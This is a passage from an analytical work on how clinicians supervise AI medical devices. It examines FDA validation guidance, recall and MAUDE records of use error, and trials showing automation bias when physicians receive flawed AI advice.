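### Testing devices that use AI

FDA has no separate validation test for AI. Its most detailed advice is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft that the agency had not finalised by October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is a priority for fiscal year 2027. Under the draft, a manufacturer that identifies a critical task should run the ordinary human factors validation test. If there is no critical task, the manufacturer can choose another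 way to evaluate usability.

The draft recognises that some models are so complex that users may be unable to check easily and independently whether a recommendation is appropriate. FDA expects more difficulty when users have little training in interpreting a model's output, when they must act urgently, when the model has no evident biological basis, and when updates keep changing it. On-screen explanations can help, but poorly designed ones can mislead, so manufacturers should test the explanations too. Telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

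For complex devices, the draft suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the AI's outputs and what they then did. Such a study would come closer to testing oversight than a test of whether people can find and understand the score.

The rules for one type of AI device still rely partly on warnings. FDA (2023) placed software that detects gastrointestinal lesions in class II, which makes it subject to special controls. Innolitics' *21 CFR 876.1520* reproduces those controls, which include clinical performance testing under the expected conditions of use and labels that warn against overreliance. Warnings are among the weakest remedies, so the clinical testing has to provide most of the assurance.

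The same software appears among the examples for the May 2026 guidance. FDA puts an improvement to the software's detection algorithm in Category 1 if the interface, users, uses, environment and labelling stay the same. That is reasonable for tasks such as finding a button. But a new algorithm can change a supervisor's work without changing the interface, because it may make different errors or make errors less often.

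In the CT example, the original tool missed 50 bleeds per 1,000 patients, and radiologists failed to catch 40% of those, so 20 patients went home with a bleed. Suppose an update reduces the tool's misses to 40, but the radiologists come to trust it more and fail to catch 60% of them. Then 24 patients go home with a bleed, so the combined result is worse even though the tool has improved. Testing the algorithm alone would not reveal this, and concluding that the interface has not changed would give nobody a reason to look for it.

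FDA is considering how much testing should happen before a product reaches the market and how much should happen after. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) is not policy, and FDA says on the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper does not set out even proposed expectations. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before marketing if the manufacturer monitored the device closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists periodic review of samples by clinicians as one possible form of monitoring. A sample of AI outputs alone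 would show only how often the AI was wrong. To learn about oversight, the reviewers would also have to check what the supervising clinician did about the errors.

### What a short session can reveal about supervision

A validation test works well for tasks that participants can perform several times in an hour. An oversight failure can happen only after the AI makes an error, which may not occur during the session. Suppose the CT tool is wrong on 2% of scans and each of 15 radiologists reads 20. Together they would see only about six errors in 300 scans, and some radiologists would see none.

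Testers can solve this by planting errors, but they have to decide how many. With one wrong scan for each radiologist, the result is imprecise. If three of the 15 miss it, the observed miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. Planting more errors gives more data but makes the tool look less reliable than it is, so the radiologists may start checking everything. The mammography simulation by Dratsch and colleagues contained many errors, so it couldn't show how the same readers would behave after months in which the tool was almost always right.

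That history is hard to recreate. In the CT example, the radiologist had seen four hundred correct scores before the wrong one. At forty seconds a scan, giving one participant the same experience would take nearly four and a half hours, and real users may have months of it. The gap after training lets testers see what people have forgotten, but not how much trust they will develop once they use the tool every day. Participants also know that someone is watching. FDA warns that people in trials of early designs can be unrealistically careful, and there is no reason to think that people in validation tests behave differently.

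The expiry-date example also raises the question of when a miss is a test artifact. A radiologist who misses a planted error might say, "I assumed the scores in the test would be right." Users of a reliable tool make much the same assumption at work, so the manufacturer is justified in calling the miss a test artifact only if something about the test made people more trusting than they would be in the hospital.

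These limits make a failed test more informative than a passed one. If most radiologists miss a plainly visible bleed when they are rested, recently trained and aware of observers, the manufacturer has strong evidence of a problem that will probably persist in ordinary work. A session can also show whether they can see and understand the tool's confidence level and know how to overrule the score in the time available. If they fail at any of these, the manufacturer has something specific to redesign. If they all succeed, they are able to supervise the tool, but the manufacturer still doesn't know whether they will keep doing so.

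To find out, someone has to study people who have used the tool longer. FDA allows human factors testing in actual use, including as part of a clinical study, when a simulation cannot reproduce the conditions of use well enough. Clinical studies usually have many more participants, which makes rare errors easier to detect. But those participants tend to have different training and closer supervision than ordinary users, so even a long study may make oversight look better than it will be in ordinary use. A hospital can check its own radiologists by placing seeded errors in their normal work, as long as someone corrects each error before it can affect a patient's care.

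## What do FDA recall records say about use error?

When a manufacturer corrects or removes a device that is already on sale, FDA publishes a recall record with a field for the cause. One of the standard entries is "Use error", which appears in fewer than one in a hundred recalls of ordinary devices and in about one in eighty recalls of devices that use AI. A recall that began with a user's error can be recorded under another cause, so these low figures do not show that people rarely misuse devices or rarely miss an AI tool's mistakes.

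### How a recall record comes about

*Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, covers the 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. In 3,788 of them, or 96%, the manufacturer found the problem itself and started the recall voluntarily. In another 145, FDA found the problem and told the manufacturer, which then started the recall. FDA formally requested one recall and ordered none. It has had the power to order device recalls since 1990 but last used it in 1992. The manufacturer therefore nearly always gives the first account of what went wrong.

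A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health has 10 working days to report this to FDA, whose staff enter the details in a database. The public record includes the manufacturer's reason for the recall, in free text, and a description of what it told customers to do. FDA then assesses the danger and assigns the recall to a class:

- **Class I:** the device will, with reasonable probability, cause serious harm or death. GAO counted 350 of these recalls (9%).
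- **Class II:** the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote. There were 3,468 (88%).
- **Class III:** the device is unlikely to cause harm. There were 116 (3%).

A recall's class depends on the danger, regardless of whose mistake created it. Recall classes are easily confused with device classes, which are numbered in the opposite order. Class III recalls are the least serious, while Class III devices are the riskiest.

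Recall records give the cause in a field called "FDA Determined Cause", but the analysis and the conclusion come mainly from the manufacturer, according to Chen, Teng and colleagues in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. FDA checks that the reasoning makes sense and deals adequately with the risk to the public. For the most serious recalls, its staff are also supposed to consider inspecting the company to establish the root cause. The manufacturer is well placed to do the analysis because it has the complaint files and the engineering data, but it also has reasons to prefer some conclusions to others.

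The recorded cause of a recall may not be final for years. FDA can change it until it terminates the recall, and 62% of the recalls in GAO's data were still ongoing. For example, FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Impella CP Smart Assist* (2024) concerns a heart pump that might interact with a catheter used in the same procedures. The instructions did not mention this interaction, and in August 2024 the manufacturer, Abiomed, told customers that it would add it. In June 2026, the record still listed the cause as "Under Investigation by firm".

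### How often "Use error" appears

In a 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues compared the causes of recalls using FDA's public data on devices cleared through the 510(k) route, where a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They separated out two groups, software-related recalls and recalls of devices on FDA's list of AI-enabled products.

| Recorded cause | 510(k) recalls, excluding AI | Software-related recalls | AI device recalls |
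|---|---|---|---|
| Use error | 273 (0.6%) | 82 (0.9%) | 2 (1.2%) |
| Device design | 6,207 (14%) | 1,405 (15%) | 13 (8%) |
| Software design | 3,103 (7%) | 3,103 (32%) | 68 (42%) |
| Labelling design | 779 (2%) | 103 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Other | 6,695 (16%) | 1,115 (12%) | 2 (1%) |
| Under investigation by firm | 4,011 (9%) | 608 (6%) | 37 (23%) |
| All causes, including those not shown | 43,100 | 9,639 | 162 |

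The percentage for AI devices is twice that for the first group, but it is based on only two recalls. If AI devices had the first group's 0.6% rate, we would expect about one such recall among 162, and two or more would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

The 32% for software design in the middle column also needs care, because Chen and colleagues found software-related recalls partly by searching the cause field for the word "software". That search would include every recall with the cause "Software design". The AI group doesn't have this problem, because membership depended on FDA's list of devices. But it includes recalls of listed devices whether or not their AI contributed to the fault.

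Chen and colleagues conclude that manufacturers of AI devices should put more work into design, user feedback and validation, because device design and software design together account for half of the AI recalls. The advice is sensible, but the table cannot show that design matters more than use error, let alone forty times as much.

One reason is that many records don't give a useful cause. In the first group, "Other", "Under investigation by firm", "Unknown or undetermined by firm" and "Pending" add up to 11,287 recalls, about 26% of the total. If one in forty of those began with a use error, the count of 273 would double. Manufacturers were still investigating 37 of the AI device recalls, and a handful of use errors among them would change the percentage a lot.

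The legal definition of a recall also keeps most individual errors, and most errors that the deployer could have prevented, out of the database. Under the regulation quoted in FDA's *Device Recall Overview*, FDA must consider the product itself to be in violation of the law. If a nurse misreads a well-designed display and the hospital retrains the nurse, no recall follows, because nobody has corrected the product. The same is true if a hospital reduces its radiologists' workload after they miss several of an AI tool's errors.

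When there is a recall, the analyst usually has to choose one cause. Suppose radiologists at several hospitals accept wrong scores from the CT tool and send patients home with bleeds, and the manufacturer responds by retraining the algorithm. The analyst could reasonably enter "software design" as the cause, but the record would then not show that radiologists had a chance to catch each error.

Finally, recalls are a poor unit for counting errors. A recall of 832 units and a recall of 12 million can each produce one record, however many people made the error. One recall can also cover several products, which FDA tracks separately. Chen and colleagues' total averages nearly 2,000 a year since 2002, when FDA's data begin, whereas GAO counted fewer than 800 recalls a year. The larger figure probably includes several entries for some recalls. Neither source includes how often people used the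 devices correctly, and Fitts and Jones's study of cockpit errors had the same gap.

### Use errors under other names

Liebel, Daugherty and colleagues (2020), in *Using the FDA MAUDE and Medical Device Recall Databases*, looked for use errors by reading recall records for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids into the body at a set rate. They began with 491 recalls from 2002 to early 2019 and discarded duplicates and records with too little detail. Two human factors engineers judged whether the recalls were use-related, and the team discussed any disagreements.

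In one use-related recall, users could insert a clip into the pump incorrectly and then force the door shut, which might break a catch inside. If someone later removed the tubing without closing a clamp, the drug could flow freely. The recorded cause was "Device Design". That is defensible because a better pump would not have let the door close on a misplaced clip. Inserting the clip incorrectly and forcing the door shut is also plainly a use error under FDA's definition.

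In another case, a pump malfunctioned and sounded an alarm, but the user cleared the alarm and kept using the pump. The recorded cause was "Other". This case closely resembles an oversight failure because the machine malfunctioned first. Liebel and colleagues suggest that such a user might have been attending to something else or facing several alarms at once. They classify the event as a use error without blaming the user.

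Liebel and colleagues conclude that filtering recalls by cause "can be unreliable". Adding up all the "Device Design" recalls would not solve the problem. They describe that category as typically use-related, which goes too far, because a badly designed part can fail without anyone touching it. They also give examples of misfiled recalls but don't say what share of the 491 were use-related, so their work cannot be used to correct the 0.6%.

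FDA's web page *Infusion Pumps* attributes many reported problems to deficiencies in design and engineering, which can cause problems directly or "contribute to user error". A field with room for only one cause cannot show that a design deficiency contributed to a user error. To find that out, someone has to read the manufacturer's explanation and the remedy.

### Two ways to refill a pump wrongly

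Two recalls involving implanted drug pumps show that similar errors can appear very differently in the database. Clinicians refill these pumps through the skin, and a mistake can give the patient an overdose.

FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Infusion Pumps & Refill Kits* (2013) is one of the rare records with the cause "Use error". It covers Codman & Shurtleff's MedStream pump, which delivers baclofen or morphine into the fluid around the spinal cord. The manufacturer's reason, "Drug flow rates exceeding programmed flow rates", does not mention a user, so a search of the reasons for words such as "inadvertently" or "incorrectly" would miss this recall. Only the remedy shows how users were involved. If air got into the reservoir, the pump could deliver too much of the drug, so Codman added a warning about air to the instructions, clarified the proper filling technique and updated its training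 materials.

Codman did not announce any change to the pump or the refill kit. The recorded cause and the remedy suggest that Codman blamed the filling technique rather than the pump. But clinicians who filled the pump before August 2013 did not have the new warning about air, so an analyst could just as reasonably have chosen a labelling cause. If that warning made the error rarer, the error was design-induced.

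The other recall began in January 2011 and concerned "pocket fills" with Medtronic's SynchroMed pumps, in which a clinician refilling the pump accidentally injects some or all of the drug into the tissue under the patient's skin. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Medtronic SynchroMed II implantable drug pump* (2011) lists the cause as "Other", although this is as clear a use error as the MedStream one. Medtronic wrote to clinicians telling them to check the needle's position throughout the refill and to watch patients closely for signs of an overdose. It also warned that various factors could make a refill more difficult. In June 2013 its representatives began visiting clinicians to deliver updated instructions.

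Medtronic, unlike Codman, undertook to redesign the template in its refill kits, a physical aid for the procedure. It left the pump unchanged, but evidently thought that better equipment could help clinicians as well as better instructions. A search of the database for "Use error" would find Codman's MedStream record, which covers 832 units, but miss Medtronic's SynchroMed record, which covers 91,369 devices.

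### One error code with two meanings

The most informative recent case involves Trividia Health's TRUE METRIX blood glucose meters, which display the code "E-5" both when blood glucose is dangerously high (above 600 mg/dL) and when something is wrong with the test strip. According to FDA's *Risks of Using TRUE METRIX Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems by Trividia Health* (2026), someone with very high glucose may assume that the strip is faulty and delay treatment. Someone with a faulty strip may assume that their glucose is very high and treat it, although it is actually normal or low. By 16 January 2026, Trividia had reported 114 serious injuries and one death associated with the problem.

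Both misreadings are use errors under FDA's definition, because the meter worked as its designers intended but the user misunderstood it, and harm could follow. Both also fail the information test from the discussion of single incidents, because the user cannot tell from the code alone which of the two situations applies.

Trividia first corrected the instructions. On 6 February 2026, it announced a change to the E-5 entry in its booklets and online guides, telling users to seek medical attention immediately if they saw the code and had symptoms of high glucose. FDA described this correction in an early alert. The new wording addressed the risk that people would mistake high glucose for a strip error, but did much less for those who mistook a strip error for high glucose. It also relied on users rereading a booklet that many had probably owned for years.

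By the end of April FDA was treating the software as part of the problem. In its safety communication of 28 April, FDA named the "software design" of the code as well as the instructions, and recommended that all users switch to another way of testing their glucose when possible. According to GAO, FDA cannot force a manufacturer to adopt its recommendations in a recall that the manufacturer started. But on 1 May Trividia Health (2026) updated its announcement to advise users to consider switching, and in notices that month it promised to tell them when a software upgrade became available.

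The resulting record, FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall TRUE METRIX SelfMonitoring Blood Glucose System* (2026), gives two different explanations for the recall. The free-text reason is that the labelling did not emphasise that E-5 could mean very high glucose or prominently explain what users should do. The cause field lists "Software design". Neither entry is "Use error", even though the danger comes from people misreading the code. The record covers just over 12 million units, and a count like Chen and colleagues' would include it as one software recall rather than a use-error recall.

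The software cause is the more convincing of the two. A better booklet could warn users about the ambiguous code, but it wouldn't make the code any clearer. With separate codes, every user could see which situation they were in, even those who never open the booklet. AI tools can have the same flaw, like the imaginary X-ray tool that showed the same "no fracture" message for wrists and necks.

### What the remedy reveals

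A recall's remedy can change while the flaw stays the same, so it does not reliably show whether the design was at fault. A manufacturer may change the product because it accepts that the design was at fault, or change only the instructions because it thinks the users were. MedStream seems to fit this pattern, and so does TRUE METRIX by May. But judged by its remedy in February, the same meter, with the same flaw, would have looked like a case of poor instructions.

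Speed is part of the explanation, because a manufacturer can send a letter within days, while new software for millions of meters takes time to develop and distribute. The manufacturer may therefore issue an instruction as a temporary measure, even when everyone involved knows that the design needs to change.

That seems to have happened with Medtronic's Paradigm and MiniMed 530G insulin pumps in 2014. According to a report on the Class II recall in diaTribe, a publication for people with diabetes, pressing the down arrow when the dose read 0.0 units took the user straight to the maximum dose, which could be 10.0 units. In *Important medical device safety information*, Medtronic told users that they did not need to return their pumps and only had to be aware of its instructions. diaTribe reported that a new design was already on the way.

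According to the notice, the down arrow stopped at zero when users set a dose with the pump's Express Bolus button instead. Medtronic had therefore already built the safer behaviour into the same pumps. For an investigator applying the redesign test, this is more useful than the company's decision to send out instructions, because it is direct evidence that a better design was feasible.

Manufacturers sometimes adopt a stronger remedy only after a weaker one has proved inadequate. GAO describes the recall of a silicone breathing tube that could obstruct a patient's airway. In 2022 the manufacturer updated its advice to customers on what to do when this happened, and in January 2024 it announced revised instructions for use. In July 2024, after 77 complaints over four years, it told customers to stop using the tubes and remove them. Anyone who studied the recall in 2023 would have seen only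 a change in advice, though the problem was not necessarily a use error.

The remedy in a recall is better evidence of what the manufacturer was able and willing to change at the time than of who was at fault. A product change is strong evidence that a change was feasible, which is what matters for calling an error design-induced. If the manufacturer changed only the instructions, that is weaker evidence that nothing else was possible, especially early in a recall. Instructions are among the weakest remedies, so an investigator should ask why the manufacturer stopped there.

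Recall records rarely show whether the remedy worked. Manufacturers can carry out "effectiveness checks", but these establish whether customers received the notice and are taking appropriate action. FDA terminates a recall once it decides that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device. It terminated the MedStream recall in September 2014, 13 months after Codman sent its warning, but that does not establish that clinicians let air into fewer pumps. Showing that would require comparing how often they made the error before and after the new instructions.

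## What do safety reports on AI medical devices show?

Chen and colleagues counted 162 recalls of AI devices, only two of which had "Use error" as the recorded cause. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 of 43 recalled AI devices (28%) had at least one reported problem with how people used them. Both figures can be right because a recall record can list only one cause, whereas Ren and colleagues looked for any usage problem with the device, whether or not it was related to the recall.

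Ren and colleagues searched for 903 AI-enabled devices, which FDA had authorised between November 1995 and August 2024, in the MAUDE database and in a collection of field safety notices from regulators' websites in 18 European countries. Manufacturers use these notices to tell customers about corrective actions. The researchers sorted the problems into 27 international categories and recorded, for each device and category, whether a problem in that category ever appeared in either source.

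Manufacturers had recalled 39% of the devices with a reported usage problem (12 of 31), about 11 times the rate for devices without one (3.6%, or 31 of 872). The two groups also differed in other ways, so Ren and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusted for characteristics such as the medical specialty and whether the AI was part of a physical machine.

The model gave a hazard ratio of 3.33. This means that, at any given time after authorisation, among devices not yet recalled, manufacturers were recalling those with a usage problem at about 3.3 times the rate of otherwise similar devices without one. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so given the model and its starting assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Ren and colleagues required only an 80% probability that a ratio was above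 1 before calling it an increased risk. An association is therefore likely, but it could be negligible, very large or anything in between.

### Did usage problems trigger the recalls?

Ren and colleagues write in their summary that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls", but their design can't establish that. They counted any problem reported up to August 2024, whether or not it came before the recall, so some of the reports may have followed the recall or even resulted from it. The European notices are themselves announcements of corrective actions. If a manufacturer recalled a device in the United States and sent European customers a notice about the same fault, the study could therefore count one corrective action as both the problem and its consequence.

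The comparison group matters too. Most of the 872 devices without a usage problem had no reports or notices of any kind, perhaps because few people used them. Ren and colleagues' counts allow a fairer comparison:

| What the reports and notices mentioned | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Human-device interface | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| Insufficient information | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| No apparent adverse event | 9 | 4 (44%) |
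| Usage | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| Output | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| Computer software | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| Anything at all | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| Nothing | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

A device can appear in several rows. Among the 77 devices with any report or notice, manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 with a usage problem (39%) and 9 of the other 46 (20%). The recall rate was thus about twice as high for devices with a usage problem, rather than 11 times as high, and with so few devices the difference could be due to chance. Devices with a report of "no apparent adverse event" had a higher recall rate than those with usage problems, although such a report gives a manufacturer little reason for a recall. Much of the raw association may exist because widely used or closely watched devices get more reports and more recalls.

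MedTech Dive reports that another study of recalls found a different leading cause, diagnostic or measurement errors. The study, led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, covered 950 AI devices and 182 recall events.

The category "usage" is also very broad. Ren and colleagues describe it as any failure to use the software as the manufacturer expected, which could include both a technician miscalibrating a scanner and a doctor relying on a wrong result. When a confusing screen misleads someone, the person coding the event could reasonably choose "usage" or "human-device interface", and the choice may depend on whom they think is to blame.

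### What people did wrong in 18 reports

Someone has to read the reports to find out what happened in the events recorded under a code. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an Australian team's analysis of 266 MAUDE reports that FDA received between January 2015 and October 2021. The reports were about devices that use machine learning, the technique behind most current AI. The team read them and attributed each event mainly to the device or mainly to its use.

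The team attributed 248 events to the device and only 18 to how people used it. But people came to harm in 10 of the 18 use problems (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). The rate of harm was therefore 4.2 times as high for use problems (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

Five of the 18 reports concerned a consumer device that records an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The users were having heart attacks, but the device classified their heart rhythm as normal. One user had a completely blocked coronary artery and delayed going to hospital because of the result. The result may have been accurate, since a heart attack does not always disturb the rhythm. The manufacturer attributed all five events to use error because the device was labelled as not detecting heart attacks.

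That explanation is incomplete, because someone with chest pain needs to know, while looking at the result, that a normal rhythm does not rule out a heart attack. If a warning beside the result would have made the misunderstanding less common, the error was design-induced, whatever the labelling contained. Five people also drew much the same wrong conclusion from the same message, which suggests that the problem was not specific to one person.

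In another event, someone planning a patient's radiotherapy from home on a small laptop accidentally clicked a function that moved the treatment target. A later review of the plan failed to catch the change, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. Human oversight failed here, but a person had made the original error, not the AI.

A third report involved software that recommends insulin doses. A clinician gave the recommended insulin but not the carbohydrate that the software had also recommended, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low. This might not have happened if the clinician had followed the whole recommendation, so the case is almost the opposite of accepting a wrong output.

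### Are use problems really four times as dangerous?

The relative risk of 4.2 describes the reports that reached FDA, and the reporting rules alone could produce a figure like that. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would probably cause death or serious injury. It generally has to report a use error without a malfunction only if someone died or was seriously injured. Harmless device problems are therefore much more likely to be reported than harmless use problems.

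Suppose 10 of 100 device problems and 10 of 100 use problems cause harm, and manufacturers report all 20 to the database. They also report 70 of the 90 harmless device problems, but only 8 of the 90 harmless use problems. The database would then show harm in 10 of 80 device reports (12.5%) and 10 of 18 use reports (56%). Use problems would appear 4.4 times as likely to cause harm, even though both kinds of problem were equally dangerous. Use problems may still be more dangerous in reality, but researchers would need a different source of data to show it.

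Most of the device problems also had little to do with AI. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, most of them about mechanical faults such as an arm that moved unexpectedly. The Australian team found only 25 events in which the main problem was an algorithm that produced a wrong or inaccurate result. In 23 of the 43 harmful events, the harm was extra exposure to X-rays, often because a scan had to be repeated.

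The main limitation for studying oversight is that the team put each event into a single category. It divided the use problems into 11 errors in operating a device and 7 cases of using one against its instructions. Neither category is meant for a person who accepts a wrong output. If an algorithm made an error and a clinician missed it, the team would most naturally have classed the event as a device problem, without marking it as an oversight failure. The 18 use problems are therefore not a count of oversight failures, and neither are the 31 devices with usage problems in the study by Ren and colleagues.

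Human oversight succeeded in 11 near misses in the reports, where users stepped in before a problem could cause harm. Some noticed that a device had calculated an overdose of insulin or radiation. But these cases can't be used to calculate how often users miss errors, because a clinician who corrects a wrong output has little reason to report it to FDA.

### Reports that blame the user

Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, hospitals and other facilities filed 11, and the remaining 14 were voluntary. The device's maker therefore usually wrote the account of what went wrong. In one report, the manufacturer wrote that the software had "functioned as designed" and that the event was a use error. Those statements do not rule out a design defect, since the TRUE METRIX meter also worked as its designers intended. The manufacturer of a radiotherapy planning device responded better in two reports,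 where it also maintained that the device had worked as designed but added that it would consider usability improvements to prevent similar errors.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and includes more examples of this kind. A blood glucose monitor made by DarioHealth accounted for 275 of the reports. The database lists 231 of those as malfunctions, but in many of them the writer blamed the user. One user had inserted an expired cartridge of test strips and got a wrong result. In another report, the user "realized that it was his own mistake", and the writer concluded that there had been "misuse of the device".

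Babic and colleagues take these cases to show that a device with many reports is not necessarily dangerous. The cases also show that a user's admission of error explains little about its cause. People often blame themselves for errors that a better design would have prevented, as many pilots probably did before Fitts and Jones studied their cockpits. An investigator would want to know whether the monitor could have detected the expired cartridge and how many other users had made the same mistake.

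Babic and colleagues give another example from HeartFlow, whose software estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. In January 2019 a patient received a false negative result, later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow's investigation attributed the false negative to an analyst's mistake and not to the software, so Babic and colleagues argue that the event should not have been classified as an "Injury". That is doubtful, because the reporting regulation lists user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury. If the analyst's job included checking the software's work, this may have been an oversight failure. The Australian team classified a similar false negative, from the same type of software, as an algorithm error. The two errors may have had different causes, or the reports' writers may just have chosen to include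 different details.

Manufacturers can also explain a reported failure in more than one way. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that some of the incidents involved problems with the data display. If the display confused users, "user confusion" does not explain why they were confused, and an investigator should examine the display.

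### What the reports leave out

FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that MAUDE reports alone can't show how often an event occurs or what caused it. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and often nobody has verified that the device caused the event. FDA also doesn't know how often people use each device.

Without usage totals, even a large change in the number of reports is hard to interpret. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to Reuters, FDA received eight reports about the system in the roughly three years it was on sale before its maker added AI in 2021. By November 2025, FDA had received at least 100 more, including reports that at least 10 people were injured. If surgeons used the system in about 12 times as many operations in the second period,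 the number of reports per operation would have stayed roughly the same. Lawsuits or publicity could also have prompted more reports. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

The number of records is an unreliable count of events. According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives over two million device reports a year, and a single event can produce four records if a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a volunteer all report it. A device with few reports can still pose a serious hazard. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about a remote patient-monitoring platform, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

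A few products also dominate the records. In Babic and colleagues' sample, the glucose monitor and a system for identifying microbes accounted for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. Researchers disagree about which products belong in such a sample. The Australian team excluded blood glucose meters because it found no evidence in their regulatory approvals that they used machine learning. By that standard, more than a quarter of Babic and colleagues' reports might not concern AI.

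The reports often lack the details needed to judge a supervisor's error. Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. The database also has no standard field for how many cases the supervisor had to review, how long each one took or how often the AI had been right before. An investigator would need all of these details to apply the substitution test.

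A new database will not fill these gaps. FDA announced in March 2026 that its Adverse Event Monitoring System would replace MAUDE in May and publish reports in real time. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the launch did not change what companies have to report. The reports will be easier to search and graph, but a graph without usage totals can mislead people as easily as a list can.

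### Why a missed AI error may never be reported

In the CT example, suppose the patient who was sent home collapses two days later and a different hospital finds the bleed. The doctors there would probably record a missed diagnosis. They may not know that the first hospital used an AI tool, and the radiologist may never hear what happened. Someone has to connect the injury with the tool before anyone files a device report. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the protocol for a planned review, lists failure to make that connection among the reasons device events go unreported, along with not knowing how to report and a culture of not reporting.

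Even someone who makes the connection may see nothing to report, because a single wrong output need not be a malfunction. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been sound, because one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. A fault would show up only across many patients, for instance if the device gave the same estimate for 100 people and only 30 had the disease. A database of individual events is poorly suited to finding such errors.

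The reports that are filed may also not show whether the AI contributed to the problem. Reuters identified at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of these (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Some of the others may have involved the AI without mentioning it, and a software problem isn't necessarily an AI error. Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that such reports rarely separate the AI's contribution from those of the hardware, the workflow and the user.

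Safety reports can therefore show that a particular failure is possible. Several similar narratives, such as the five reports from people having heart attacks, can justify an investigation. An unusually detailed report might establish that a supervisor missed an AI's error. But the database cannot show how often supervisors miss such errors, and a lack of reports is not evidence that they catch them.

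Reviewing cases directly can reveal much more than safety reports do. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 1,469 consultations at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians received advice from a large language model, a type of AI that generates text. Reviewers identified actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and 67 of them appeared in the clinicians' final notes. If that means the clinicians accepted the advice, they missed about 58% of the harmful recommendations. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events that investigators attributed to the tool. Clinicians can thus accept harmful advice in many consultations without an injury that would prompt a report. The reviewers could count such cases in the Kenyan consultations because they had both the AI's recommendation and the clinician's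 notes for each patient.

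## Why do people who supervise AI keep missing its errors?

The reviewers in Kenya searched real consultations for the AI's errors. In an experiment, researchers can plant the errors and then change the screen, the workload or the order of the work. If the miss rate changes among comparable people, the design caused at least some of the misses. If some people reliably catch more errors than others under the same conditions, individual error becomes a better explanation.

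This problem is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a task still leaves people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. They also lose the skills they need to take over, because they no longer practise them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps and may run commands or send messages.

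### Automation bias

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which only the AI's advice differed between groups. The 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half were offered the original recommendations, and half were offered a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases among physicians offered the original recommendations, and in 76.1% among those offered the altered version.

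Those percentages cover all six cases, including the three with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group would have chosen a wrong diagnosis in about 38% of the cases with planted errors, about four times as often as comparable physicians who received unaltered advice.

This result shows a weakness in the substitution test. A substitute would probably have diagnosed any one of the flawed cases correctly, so an investigator looking at a single miss might blame the physician. The randomised comparison shows that the wrong advice caused much of the problem. It doesn't show whether presenting the advice differently would have helped, because the researchers did not vary the presentation. The study also had no group without AI, so we don't know how the physicians would have done alone.

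NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that all 44 clinicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and that about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT. The course did not fully protect them from AI errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

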